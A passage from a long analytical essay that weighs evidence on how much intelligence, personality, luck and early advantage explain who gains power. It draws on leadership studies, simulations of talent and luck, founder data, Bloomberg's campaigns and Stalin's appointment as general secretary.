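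This is decent evidence that the benefits of intelligence tail off, and weaker evidence that they reverse. Only 171 of the managers took the intelligence test. Judging from the average and spread of their scores, about 40 scored above the peak, and only about a dozen reached the point where Antonakis and colleagues report a clear decline. The researchers also fitted a parabola, a curve that has to fall after it peaks, so a plateau in the data could look like a decline.

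The ratings also measure only how the managers came across. Antonakis and colleagues say that a very intelligent leader might be effective without seeming so. They also expect the peak to come at a much higher level of intelligence for chief executives, whose work is more about strategy. The Swedish data fit that expectation, as chief executives' pay and the size of their firms rose with the three traits in nearly a straight line. However, the army's nine bands are too coarse at the top to reveal a decline among the exceptionally intelligent.

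### The IQs of American presidents

Lists of presidents' IQs circulate widely online, although few if any presidents have a certified test score. Simonton (2018), in *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, explains where the more serious estimates come from. In 1926 the psychologist Catharine Cox estimated IQs for 301 eminent people from records of their early lives, comparing the ages at which they did things with the ages at which most people do them. Only eight were American presidents, the latest being Ulysses Grant.

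Simonton filled in the missing values statistically from two other ratings, one from presidential biographers and one from people who read anonymised biographical extracts. The second, which he calls Intellectual Brilliance, covers qualities such as curiosity, artistic interests and idealism as well as intelligence. For most presidents, the "IQ" is therefore estimated from other people's impressions of their character.

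Presidents' estimated IQs correlate at 0.31 to 0.34 with historians' ratings of their performance. Once Simonton allowed for years in office, wars, scandals, assassination and status as a war hero, the link was no longer statistically significant. Intellectual Brilliance had a higher correlation with the ratings, at 0.56. But historians may well have formed their views of a president's mind and of his achievements from the same books.

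A more basic problem is selection on winners. Everyone in the sample had already become president, so these figures cannot show whether intelligence helps anyone reach the White House. The limited evidence on elections suggests, if anything, that it hurts. Antonakis and colleagues cite earlier work by Simonton in which the brightest presidents had won by the narrowest margins. Warren Harding, who had the lowest Brilliance score, won in a year when circumstances favoured his party.

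### Ruthlessness and social skill

The noncognitive ability that Swedish army psychologists looked for consists mostly of admirable qualities, but popular accounts of how people get to the top often give more credit to nastier ones. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, tested whether unpleasant people gain more power at work. They tracked down American students about 14 years after the students had filled in personality questionnaires at university or business school.

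In the first study, 457 people reported their influence over decisions, their control over subordinates and their rank. Those who had been more disagreeable as students, meaning more selfish, quarrelsome and cold, had no more power than the others. The standardised effect, which can be read much like a correlation, was 0.05 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect for extraversion, which covers sociability, energy and assertiveness, was 0.25. In the second study, coworkers also rated the 214 participants, and the results were almost identical. Disagreeable people did no better in organisations with a combative culture.

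The coworkers' ratings suggest why. Anderson and colleagues asked about four kinds of behaviour and compared each with the person's power and student personality.

| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | With earlier disagreeableness | With earlier extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, such as building alliances with influential people | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| Competent | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.28 |
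| Communal, such as caring about others' well-being | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| Dominant and aggressive, such as intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Intimidating others goes with having more power. But people who intimidate others also tend to be ungenerous, which goes with having less power, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Extraverts did more of everything that went with power. Disagreeable people rose as often as agreeable ones, so people still see plenty of unpleasant bosses. Anderson and colleagues add that having power can make people behave worse, so some of those bosses may have been nicer before they gained it.

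Among 317 people in the first study, university grades did not predict power either. That isn't strong evidence against an effect of intelligence, because grades measure intelligence only roughly. Everyone in the sample had also got into a selective university, and this narrower range of ability would hide much of any effect.

A questionnaire about disagreeableness is also a limited measure of ruthlessness. Somebody who is charming for ten years and then betrays an ally at the decisive moment might well score as agreeable. Offices also restrict what a ruthless person can do, whereas some dictators could have their rivals shot. According to Medical Xpress (2020), Anderson said that his findings are not direct evidence about electoral politics, but he expected some parallels because politicians also need alliances, and toxic behaviour makes alliances hard to keep.

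Research on psychopathic tendencies, which combine boldness with impulsiveness and a lack of concern for others, comes closer to measuring ruthlessness. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé pooled 92 studies and found that people with these tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders. But Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill executive suites. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms write that such leaders were slightly less effective and that their employees strongly disliked them. The advantage in becoming a leader appeared among men, while women with the same tendencies got worse ratings as leaders.

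*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) pooled earlier studies and found that narcissists were more likely to emerge as leaders, but that extraversion explained the whole effect. The people around them rated them no more effective than other leaders, although narcissists rated themselves more highly. The paper also describes an experiment in which groups without an appointed leader met over several weeks. After the first meeting, members described the narcissists among them as confident and entertaining, but by the end they called them hostile, arrogant and cold. Narcissism should therefore help most where people choose leaders after a short acquaintance, as interview panels and many voters do.

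Social skill looks more promising than ruthlessness as an explanation of who gains power, and political behaviour has the highest correlation with power in Anderson's table (0.49). But the researchers measured political behaviour and power at the same time, and partly through the same coworkers. A department head has more opportunity to build alliances with influential people than a junior analyst does, so some of the correlation probably arises because power helps people make connections. The correlation for extraversion is smaller but more trustworthy, because the students filled in their questionnaires before their careers began.

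Extraversion, however, is a liking for company, and some sociable people are bad at persuading others. Self-monitoring, the habit of reading a situation and adjusting one's behaviour to suit it, is closer to a skill. According to *Do Chameleons Lead Better?* (Lei, 2023), some earlier studies found that people high in self-monitoring were more likely to emerge as leaders, while others found no significant link. Findings on how effective they were as leaders ranged from positive to negative.

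## Why the most intelligent person is rarely the most powerful

LeCun's argument about Einstein relied on a few famous scientists. Katja Grace makes the objection better by considering how much intelligence helps people in general. She doubts that intelligence outweighs other advantages, and notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only modestly more than average. Elected representatives are smarter than average, but she describes the difference as only "a slightly shifted curve". Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test, has little influence on the world.

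Grace also notes that some writers, comedians and songwriters get rich and famous by impressing audiences with their intelligence. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, get rich and famous less often. She argues that if intelligence were so useful for strategy, using it that way should bring at least as much success as showing it off. But she concedes that the difference may only reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few winners. A comedian can sell the same joke to millions of people, and most engineers can't sell their work that way. Her comparison is also about wealth and fame rather than power.

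A person's intelligence can also benefit others more than it benefits them. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and Patel thinks they helped it build a global empire. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that test scores correlate only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with prosperity among nations. Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because prosperity and schooling also raise test scores. But if Jones is right, we would underestimate how much intelligence adds to a group's power if we looked only at individual careers.

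### Why the extremes come apart

Even when two things are correlated, the people who are most extreme in one are seldom the most extreme in the other. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, introduces this pattern with an example from basketball. Height is useful in the sport, but many thousands of American men who are taller than the average National Basketball Association player, who is about 6 feet 7 inches, don't play in the league.

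His explanation is that there are many more people who are slightly less extreme. Suppose that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated. For every ten people at least four SDs above average in intelligence, more than 400 are at least three SDs above. The most conscientious of the ten will typically be about 1.5 SDs above average in that trait, and the most conscientious of the 400 about three. Adding the two traits gives roughly 5.5 for the most conscientious person in the smaller group and 6 for the one in the larger group. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger, less intelligent group, even though intelligence accounts for half of wealth and never reduces it.

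Lewis also considers whether too much of a good trait can be harmful, as when a very tall player loses agility. He guesses that such trade-offs are common, but it would be odd if every case had one. Very high intelligence might similarly put followers off, as Simonton's model of leadership implies, but we don't need to assume this to explain why the cleverest people aren't in charge.

### The arithmetic

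To see what Grace's observations imply, we can assume that intelligence and power are jointly normal among the world's roughly five billion adults, with a correlation, r, of 0.3. This means that both follow bell curves, and that average power rises in a straight line with intelligence, with the same scatter around the line at every level. Power has no natural unit, but we could rank everybody by power and give each person the position on a bell curve that matches their rank. Nobody has done this, and the model is only an illustration.

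An r of 0.3 is probably a little high. Strenze's estimates were 0.23 for income and 0.25 for becoming a group's leader. Antonakis and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found 0.17 for other people's ratings of a leader's performance. *Genetics, leadership position, and well-being* compares the genetic variants associated with holding a leadership position with those associated with other traits. The resulting genetic correlations, which differ from ordinary correlations, are 0.20 for intelligence, 0.40 for risk tolerance and 0.11 for height. These results for ordinary leadership positions don't support Patel's suspicion that height might predict extreme power better than intelligence does, though extreme power could be different.

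In the model, people who are z SDs above the mean in power average r × z SDs above the mean in intelligence. The rest of their advantage comes from things such as money, ambition and luck.

The most powerful 0.1% of people are at least 3.09 SDs above average in power, and their mean is about 3.37. Multiplying that mean by 0.3 gives 1.01 SDs, or an IQ of 115. The median chief executive of a large Swedish firm has an IQ of about 114. These executives are rarer than one man in a thousand, so the model predicts about 118 for them, which is still close to the actual figure.

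If power follows a bell curve, the most powerful of five billion adults would typically be about 6.3 SDs above average in power. Multiplying by the 0.3 correlation between power and intelligence gives a predicted intelligence 1.9 SDs above average, or an IQ of about 128. Around 150 million adults would score higher. The prediction is loose because people with the same power differ in intelligence with an SD of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.95, which is about 14 IQ points. An IQ of 115 or 140 would not be surprising.

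A person with an IQ of 160 is four SDs above average in intelligence, so their expected power is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 SDs above average. The top 0.1% starts at 3.09 SDs, which is 1.89 above their expected power. Dividing 1.89 by the scatter of 0.95 gives 1.98, and about 2.4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Their chance of reaching the top 0.1% is therefore about 2.4%, which is 24 times the chance for a person picked at random.

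The table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

| Correlation between intelligence and power | Average IQ of the most powerful 0.1% | Expected IQ of the most powerful person | Chance that someone with an IQ of 160 reaches the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 105 | 109 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 110 | 119 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 115 | 128 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 125 | 147 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 135 | 166 | 34% |

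Even if the correlation between intelligence and power were 0.7, which would be very high for a human trait and worldly success, about 25,000 adults would be more intelligent than we would expect the most powerful person to be. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance that the most intelligent person is also the most powerful is two or three in a million. If the two were unrelated, it would be one in five billion.

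So the first premise of the objection, that the most intelligent humans would rule if intelligence brought power, is false unless the correlation is close to 1. Their not ruling is about as likely if intelligence is very useful as if it hardly helps. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how much a person's expected power rises with each extra SD of intelligence. In this model, that slope equals the correlation r. An IQ of 160 triples a person's chance of reaching the top 0.1% of power if r is 0.1, and multiplies it by about 100 if r is 0.5.

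This refutes the argument from Einstein, but Grace's version holds up fairly well. She argued that intelligence is one advantage among many, which is consistent with a slope of 0.3. The share of the variation in power associated with intelligence is r², or 9%, which leaves 91% for everything else. Mensa's obscurity is weaker evidence. With r at 0.3, a random thousand people from the top 2% in intelligence would include only about seven from the top 0.1% in power. Mensa's members also chose to join, so they aren't a random sample. Lewis raises this concern about high-IQ societies in general. A busy minister may have less use for one than a clever person who lacks intelligent company.

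The model is most reliable for the top 0.1%, where there are data to compare it with. The figure for the most powerful person alive assumes that the straight line continues far beyond what researchers have measured. The line might flatten, as the earnings of Swedish men suggest, or get steeper, as those of Finnish and Norwegian men do. Power also isn't divided smoothly among people, because a country has only one president, however many people are nearly qualified.

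### Gifted children who did not become famous

People have made the same statistical mistake about gifted children. Hunter College Elementary School in New York uses an intelligence test to select very young children. *Genius Revisited*, a 1993 book, surveyed 210 former pupils whose average IQ on entry had been 157. More than 80% had at least a master's degree, and many were doctors, lawyers or professors. The book still expressed disappointment that none had revolutionised a field.

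The essay *Genius Revisited Revisited* replies that this was too much to expect of one school. Perhaps one American in a million wins a Nobel Prize in science. Even if each of the school's 600 or so pupils from that period had one chance in 600, more than 1,600 times the national rate, the probability that none would win would be (1 − 1/600)^600, or about 37%. The pupils were also less exceptional as adults than their scores implied, because tests taken at four or five predict adult scores imperfectly. The essay estimates that their average fell from 157 to about 133. That is the same r × z calculation, with a correlation of about 0.6 between the early and later scores.

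Lewis Terman's study of gifted Californian children has drawn a similar complaint. According to Nautilus, Terman rejected Luis Alvarez and William Shockley because they scored too low, but both later won Nobel Prizes in physics, and none of the children he chose won one. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, simulated his selection from 168,000 candidates. They found that he was unlikely to pick future winners, mostly because winners are so rare and his minimum score was so high. His failure to pick any doesn't show that intelligence is irrelevant to winning.

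Results for larger groups of extremely able children are more positive. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes two groups, 579 people in all, who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on mathematical or verbal reasoning by age 13. About three decades later, 44% of one group and 37% of the other had doctorates, compared with under 2% of the general population. They included a deputy assistant to an American president, a vice president of a Fortune 500 company, and a lawyer who had argued more than ten cases before the Supreme Court. If the correlation between ability and power is 0.3, about 13 of the 579 should reach the top 0.1% in power. Nobody has ranked them by power, so we can't check this prediction, but their careers look more consistent with it than with the gifted taking over.

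### People who do not want power

A common reply to the objection is that very intelligent people could have power but prefer to do other things. Able people do differ in what they want. Lubinski and Benbow report a study of 714 doctoral students at leading American science and engineering programmes. Those who had become leaders in their fields by 50 had scored higher on self-confidence and dominance early in graduate school, and devoted more time to their careers. *Being Smart Is Not Enough* adds that personality and vocational interests help predict who intends to lead, even after accounting for cognitive ability.

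But a lack of interest in power makes the measured slope too low only if intelligent people are less interested than everybody else. Suppose a tenth of people at every level of intelligence seek power, and nobody gets it without trying. Then 24% of power-seekers with an IQ of 160 reach the top 0.1%, compared with 1% of all power-seekers, so the ratio is still 24. If only a twentieth of people with an IQ of 160 sought power, while a tenth of the whole population still did, 48% of the seekers with that IQ would succeed and the ratio would double to 48.

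Intelligent people are plausibly less interested in power because they have more attractive alternatives, such as medicine and research, but there is little direct evidence for this. Many former Hunter pupils, particularly women, deliberately avoided the most demanding careers, but the survey had no comparison group of ordinary pupils, who might have done the same. Lubinski and Benbow find that very able people, like other people, differ strikingly in how many hours they are willing to work, but this doesn't suggest that they are less ambitious on average. Defending the claim that intelligence brings power on these grounds would require evidence of a difference in ambition, beyond the example of Einstein preferring physics.

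### Looking only at winners

Biographies of rulers have a different problem, selection on winners, which means inferring the causes of success from successful people alone. Suppose a historian finds that 90 out of 100 dictators were ruthless. If 90% of the people who tried and failed to become dictators were just as ruthless, ruthlessness made no difference to who succeeded. The same mistake can make intelligence look important. The NZ Herald mentions that Mark Zuckerberg, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Lady Gaga all attended a programme for talented youth at Johns Hopkins University. To learn about the value of talent from this, we would need to know how many others attended and what became of them.

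Selection can also make a useful trait look harmful, an effect statisticians call Berkson's paradox. A reader commenting on Lewis's essay gives the example of the SAT. Among all students who take it, those who do well in mathematics tend to do well in the verbal part too. Within a single university the relation can reverse, because the university admits people with similar total scores, so a student who is weaker in one part has to be stronger in the other.

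Something similar could happen in politics. Suppose a candidate needs ten points to become president and can earn them through brilliance or popular appeal. Someone with seven points for brilliance needs only three for appeal. Among candidates who just qualify, the brightest are therefore the least appealing, even though both qualities helped them qualify. This might be why Simonton found that the brightest American presidents had won by the narrowest margins.

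Promotion decisions might explain part of the fall in leadership ratings that Antonakis and colleagues found among managers with IQs above about 120. Companies may have promoted some very bright managers despite their poor social skills, and moved those who were both bright and socially skilled into higher posts, outside the sample. The researchers adjusted for personality, which should remove some of this effect, but a personality questionnaire doesn't measure social skill directly.

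As evidence, the careers of dictators, founders and conquerors have the same weakness, because historians write mostly about those who succeeded. A biography can still show what a conqueror did and who supplied his army, but to judge how much his skill helped, we also need to know about rivals who had similar armies and lost.

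## Founders and billionaires: skill, luck and early advantage

Researchers can study founders who failed as well as those who succeeded, which they can't do with conquerors, because investors keep records of the companies they backed, whether or not those companies survived. Experimenters can also assign early advantages at random and measure the effects.

Founders' outcomes are extremely unequal. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, account for more than two thirds of the total market value of all the companies it has funded. Human abilities vary much less. Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018) point out in *Talent vs Luck* that nobody has an IQ of 1,000 or works a billion times more hours than anybody else. Something must turn modest differences between people into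 enormous differences in wealth.

### How a small lead grows

A founder first has to enter the market, which takes an idea and enough money to live on until the business provides an income. Outsiders can't observe the founder's ability directly, so they judge by a first success, such as winning a large customer. That success makes it easier to attract investors, engineers and other customers. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) describes how a good record overcomes the reluctance of suppliers and customers to commit to a new firm until they know that others are doing so. With more capital and better staff, the firm grows faster, and each year's growth adds to the base for the next.

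Microsoft is a common example. According to Warwick Business School's *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy*, an early introduction to IBM's chairman gave the company a foothold in computing, and customers were later locked in because they needed compatible software. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, adds that the connection came through Bill Gates's mother. Gates still had to exploit it, which he did by keeping Microsoft's right to sell its operating system to IBM's competitors. That right proved worth far more than the original contract.

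Favouring early winners can be sensible even when they were mostly lucky. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2024) models an organisation trying to identify its most able member from a series of results. Even if the results are almost entirely random, the organisation does best by biasing its final choice towards whoever won early. Investors and employers therefore have a reason to favour early winners, which prolongs the effects of early luck.

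How much an early lead matters depends on whether it also changes the rate of growth. Suppose Maya and Leo are equally skilled and each starts a company worth $100,000. In the first year, Maya's main customer places a huge order and Leo's main customer goes bankrupt, for reasons neither founder could have foreseen. Maya's company doubles in value to $200,000, while Leo's is still worth $100,000.

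| | Leo, growing 20% a year | Maya, growing 20% a year | Maya, growing 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first year | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Ten years later | $619,000 | $1.2 million | $2.8 million |
| Twenty years later | $3.8 million | $7.7 million | $38 million |

If both companies grow at 20%, Maya stays twice as rich as Leo, although the gap in dollars widens every year. If her first success brings better engineers and cheaper loans that raise her growth to 30%, she ends up ten times as rich.

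### Experiments with luck

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how success leads to more success. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to hear, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so each song had eight separate chances to succeed or fail.

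Downloads among people who saw no download counts served as a measure of a song's quality. In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among these independent listeners. The hits also varied more from world to world than chance differences between groups of independent listeners could explain. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

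Unlike songs, founders have to hire staff and raise money. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt, who also worked on the Swedish study of top earners, and three colleagues later gave random boosts to real people's projects. Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, describes the four experiments. In one, the researchers chose 200 new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that had no backers and donated to a random half of them. Of the projects they donated to, 70% went on to attract at least one other donor, compared with 39% of the rest. The projects they donated to received an average of 2.49 later donations, and the others received 1.11.

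On Epinions, a site that paid reviewers whose work readers found useful, the researchers picked 305 good new reviews and rated a random subset "very helpful". Two weeks later, those reviews had received an average of 14.9 further positive ratings, compared with 11.4 for the rest. On Wikipedia, they gave awards to randomly chosen editors from the most productive 1%, who then received more awards from other editors. In the fourth experiment, they added a dozen signatures to petitions on Change.org and found no significant effect. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated it with 400 closely matched petitions and a wider range of boosts, and found that more early signatures led to more later ones.

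Larger early boosts helped little more than small ones. In a further Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects with no initial donation attracted other donors, compared with 74% of those that received one donation and 87% of those that received four. The difference between one donation and four was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that cumulative advantage may not produce extreme inequality unless people also differ in quality or starting position.

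These results look more like Maya growing at 20% than at 30%. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, note that the boosts multiplied people's rate of success by a factor that stayed mostly stable over time. They also cite a study of European research grants, in which applicants just above the cut-off went on to win money at about twice the rate of those just below it. Such early luck can double a person's success, which matters a great deal in an ordinary career but doesn't come close to explaining a billionaire's wealth. However, the experiments mostly lasted only weeks, and none tested an advantage like a contract with IBM.

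### A simulation of talent and luck

Pluchino and colleagues wanted to show that luck could produce very large fortunes. Their simulation places 1,000 people at random, fixed points on a square map. Each has a talent between 0 and 1, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and an SD of 0.1, and each starts with 10 units of capital. Around them drift 500 events, half lucky and half unlucky. The simulation then repeats the same procedure 80 times, with each step standing for six months of a forty-year career:

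1. Every event moves a short distance in a random direction.
2. If an unlucky event comes close to a person, that person's capital halves.
3. If a lucky event comes close, the capital doubles with a probability equal to the person's talent. Otherwise nothing happens.

In a typical run, the 20 richest people finished with 44% of all the capital. The richest person had 2,560 units of capital and a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented person, at 0.89, finished with less than one unit. Over 10,000 runs, the richest person's talent averaged 0.667, or two thirds of a standard deviation above the mean.

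The simulation's rules make a result like this likely, because they let luck vary far more than talent. Talent affects only whether a person profits from a lucky event. It can't prevent misfortune, find opportunities or increase what an opportunity is worth. In the typical run, people met an average of 1.35 lucky events per career, so someone with a talent of 0.8 would gain, on average, only about a quarter of a doubling more than someone with 0.6. The number of lucky events ranged from none to ten, and ten successful doublings multiply a person's capital by 1,024.

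Even so, talent helps in the simulation. If two people each meet eight lucky events and no unlucky ones, the one with a talent of 0.61 has about a 2% chance (0.61⁸) of exploiting all eight, while the one with a talent of 0.89 has a 39% chance. Across 100 runs, the most talented people finished with about 63 units on average, compared with 33 for people of average talent.

Pluchino and colleagues also misread one of their own results. They plotted the talents of the richest people, found a bell curve that peaks at a moderately high level, and took this as proof that luck matters more than talent at the top. But very talented people are rare, so they would be rare among the richest even if talent helped a lot. Dividing the curve for the richest by the curve for the whole population shows how the chance of finishing richest changes with talent. That chance rises until a talent of about 0.95,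 which almost nobody has, and someone with 0.8 is more than three times as likely to finish richest as someone with 0.6. The paper does acknowledge that a talented individual has better prospects.

### Why the most extreme success can be misleading

Denrell and Liu's work on early luck suggests that, beyond some point, greater success can be a sign of less skill. The Doctor Will See You Now describes their simulation of a 50-round game in which each win or loss made the same result more likely in the next round. Players differed in skill and in how strongly one round affected the next. The most skilled players tended to win about 40 rounds, and those who won all 50 were less skilled on average. An early win and a strong tendency for wins to repeat make a perfect score more likely than skill alone does.

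Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, isolate the cause in a simpler model. Each of 50 firms has a skill of either 1 (high) or 0 (low), and its performance is its skill plus a random amount of luck that stays fixed for life. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%. The share of highly skilled firms keeps rising if luck follows a bell curve, but if luck has a long tail, so that a few firms are enormously lucky, the share rises at first and then falls back towards half, where it started.

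To see why, consider a firm whose performance is x. A highly skilled firm needed x − 1 points of luck to get there and a low-skilled one needed x. In the long-tailed version, the probability of drawing an amount of luck x is proportional to 1/(1 + x²). The odds that the firm is highly skilled are therefore

(1 + x²) / (1 + (x − 1)²)

With bell-curve luck, the odds are e^(x − ½) instead. The table converts both into probabilities.

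| Performance | Chance of high skill with bell-curve luck | Chance of high skill with long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 33% |
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 55% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 50.5% |

When luck has a long tail, a performance of 2 is decent evidence of skill, but a performance of 100 is almost no evidence, because skill adds only one point, which hardly matters to a firm that lucky. The result also requires luck to last. When Denrell and colleagues made firms draw new luck in every period, the survivors became steadily more skilled, whether or not luck had a long tail.

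Large fortunes probably involve lasting, long-tailed luck, as Microsoft's did. But Denrell and Liu's model also caps the value of skill at one point while leaving luck unlimited. If a skilled founder's company grows a little faster every year, skill compounds too, and the largest fortunes could belong to very skilled people. Ability levels off among top earners in Sweden, which fits Denrell and Liu's idea, but the evidence from Finland and Norway, where ability keeps rising, doesn't support it.

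### Evidence for skill

Gelastopoulos and colleagues show that counting how often someone succeeds isn't enough to separate skill from luck. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball. You draw a ball, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. Early draws are luck, but each makes its colour more likely later, so some urns end up producing mostly black balls and others mostly red. Now suppose each urn instead has a fixed chance of producing black, picked at random between 0 and 1 at the start. The two processes generate every possible sequence with exactly the same probability. If black balls are successes, no statistical test on track records alone can tell people who differ in talent from identical people whose early luck made later success more likely.

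This complicates the best-known finding on repeat founders. Gompers and colleagues used a database of American companies that had raised venture capital, money from firms that buy shares in young companies. They counted a founder as successful if the company went public or had filed to do so by the end of 2007. Other things being equal, founders who had succeeded once had a 30% chance of succeeding with their next company, so most did not repeat their success. The chance was 21% for first-time founders and 22% for founders who had failed before. Skill could explain the successful founders' advantage, but so could the reputation that a first success brings.

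Founders' good timing is harder to attribute to reputation. Of the computer companies that started in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those that started in 1985. Founders who had picked a good industry and year the first time were more likely to do so again, even after Gompers and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between industries. A founder's reputation can attract engineers to her own company, but it can't make her competitors succeed too. The researchers found no sign that greater wealth explained the good timing, so picking the right industry and year looks like a competence.

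Reputation seems to have helped too. Founders who had timed their first company well also tended to outperform others in the same industry and year with their next one. This doesn't seem to be simply because they were better managers, since founders who had outperformed their peers the first time were no more likely to pick a good industry and year later. Gompers and colleagues suggest instead that a record of good timing attracts better staff and customers. Backing from a leading venture capital firm also improved the prospects of first-time founders and those who had failed, but made no difference to founders who had already succeeded, presumably because they no longer needed an investor's help to attract staff and customers.

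Experience helps as well. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) linked official American records of firms, workers and owners. It found that the founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand new companies were on average 45 years old when they started them. Founders who had already worked in the same industry were much more likely to succeed. The young dropout is therefore an exception. But twenty years in an industry also bring savings and contacts, which are resources more than skills.

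Researchers can avoid inferring ability from success by measuring it before a career begins. *Smart and Illicit* (Levine and Rubinstein, 2016) uses test scores from participants' youth, taken from the same long-running American survey as Zagorsky's study of IQ and wealth. Earlier research had treated all self-employed people as entrepreneurs, making "little distinction between Michael Bloomberg and a hot dog vendor", in the words of the economist Edward Glaeser. *Smart and Illicit* separates owners of incorporated businesses from other self-employed people. An incorporated business is legally distinct from its owner, who therefore risks less of their own money. In the survey, the median incorporated owner earned about 50% more per hour than the median employee, while the median unincorporated owner earned about 15% less.

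As teenagers, the incorporated owners scored higher on aptitude tests, had more self-esteem and engaged in more illicit activities than other people. High scores and rule-breaking together predicted incorporation especially well, and people with both saw their earnings rise much more than others did when they became incorporated owners. Among unincorporated owners, the same combination went with lower earnings, so a willingness to break rules seems to pay only in some kinds of work. Levine and Rubinstein warn that their results don't show what would happen if a random person were made to incorporate. Most of these businesses were also small, with a median of two employees in the first year, so the study can't show whether the same traits produce billionaires.

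### Family money

Levine and Rubinstein report that incorporated owners also tend to come from higher-income families. A founder whose parents can pay the rent can survive a bad first year or try again. In the simulation of talent and luck, everyone starts with the same capital, which removes this advantage.

Forbes's recent lists class roughly two thirds of the world's billionaires as self-made, meaning that they did not simply inherit their fortunes. This is weaker evidence of merit than it sounds, because Forbes's scale for the richest Americans counts people as self-made even if wealthy parents gave them a head start. Also, if about a third of billionaires inherited their fortunes, that third came from a tiny group of heirs, so having billionaire parents improves a person's odds far more than any talent does. Still, most billionaires did start or greatly expand a business, and the vast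 majority of people from comfortable families never do anything comparable.

### From wealth to office

A founder who controls a company has power over its employees, but power over everybody else usually requires political office or influence over the people who hold it. Michael Bloomberg, who made his fortune selling financial data to banks, tried twice to use his money to win office, and succeeded once.

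In 2001 he ran for mayor of New York. He switched from the Democratic Party to the Republican, which spared him a crowded Democratic primary. He spent about $74 million of his own money, more than four times as much as his Democratic opponent, Mark Green, and won by about 35,000 votes out of roughly 1.5 million. He had never held office before, and he now ran the country's largest police force and school system. He probably would have had no chance without the money, but it was not enough by itself. The election took place eight weeks after the September 11 attacks, which had suddenly made the outgoing Republican mayor, Rudy Giuliani, very popular. Giuliani endorsed him, and with a margin that small, the endorsement may have decided the result.

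Bloomberg had served three terms as mayor when he entered the race for the Democratic presidential nomination in November 2019. He spent about $1 billion in little more than three months. He skipped the first four states and relied on advertising to try to win the many that voted on 3 March 2020. Just before that date, two of Joe Biden's moderate rivals withdrew and endorsed Biden, which gave voters who wanted a moderate an obvious alternative to Bloomberg. Bloomberg won only the territory of American Samoa and withdrew the next day.

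Bloomberg's abilities can't have changed enough to explain why he won in New York and lost the 2020 presidential primary, and he had far more money the second time. In New York he was little known, and his spending made him familiar to voters in a race against one main opponent. In 2020 voters already knew his rivals, and party leaders had begun to unite behind one of them. The power he won in New York was also temporary. When his third term as mayor ended, he kept his company and his fortune, but command of the police passed to his successor.

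## How twentieth-century dictators rose through appointments

Bloomberg lost command of New York's police because other people decided who would be the next mayor. Joseph Stalin, at first a little-known associate of more dazzling revolutionaries, also held a post that his colleagues could take away. Between 1922 and 1929 he used it to replace those colleagues, until nobody remained who could dismiss him. *And Then There Was One!* (Svolik, 2012) quotes a historian's view that Stalin arguably came to hold "the greatest power over the greatest number of people in history".

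### The secretary's job

The Bolsheviks, the communist party that seized power in Russia in 1917, ran the country through a chain of committees. On paper, authority came from below. Party members elected local committees, which sent delegates to a national congress. The congress elected a Central Committee, which elected the Politburo, about seven men who made the main decisions under Vladimir Lenin. A small office called the Secretariat handled staffing, records and correspondence.

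On 3 April 1922 the Central Committee put Stalin in charge of this office with the new title of general secretary. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary*, his colleagues valued him as a tough and efficient organiser, and the job looked managerial. Earlier secretaries had not become powerful. Souvarine, a French communist who became a critic of Stalin, names several who did the work without encroaching on the Central Committee's authority. One of them, Vyacheslav Molotov, held the job for a year before Stalin and stayed on as his subordinate.

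So the office alone did not make its holder a dictator. But the earlier secretaries had worked under a healthy Lenin, whereas Lenin had the first of several strokes seven weeks after Stalin's appointment. Stalin also inherited a method from Lenin, who had already used the Secretariat for political purposes and fought to win the elections of congress delegates, as Getty (2005) points out in *Stalin as Prime Minister*.

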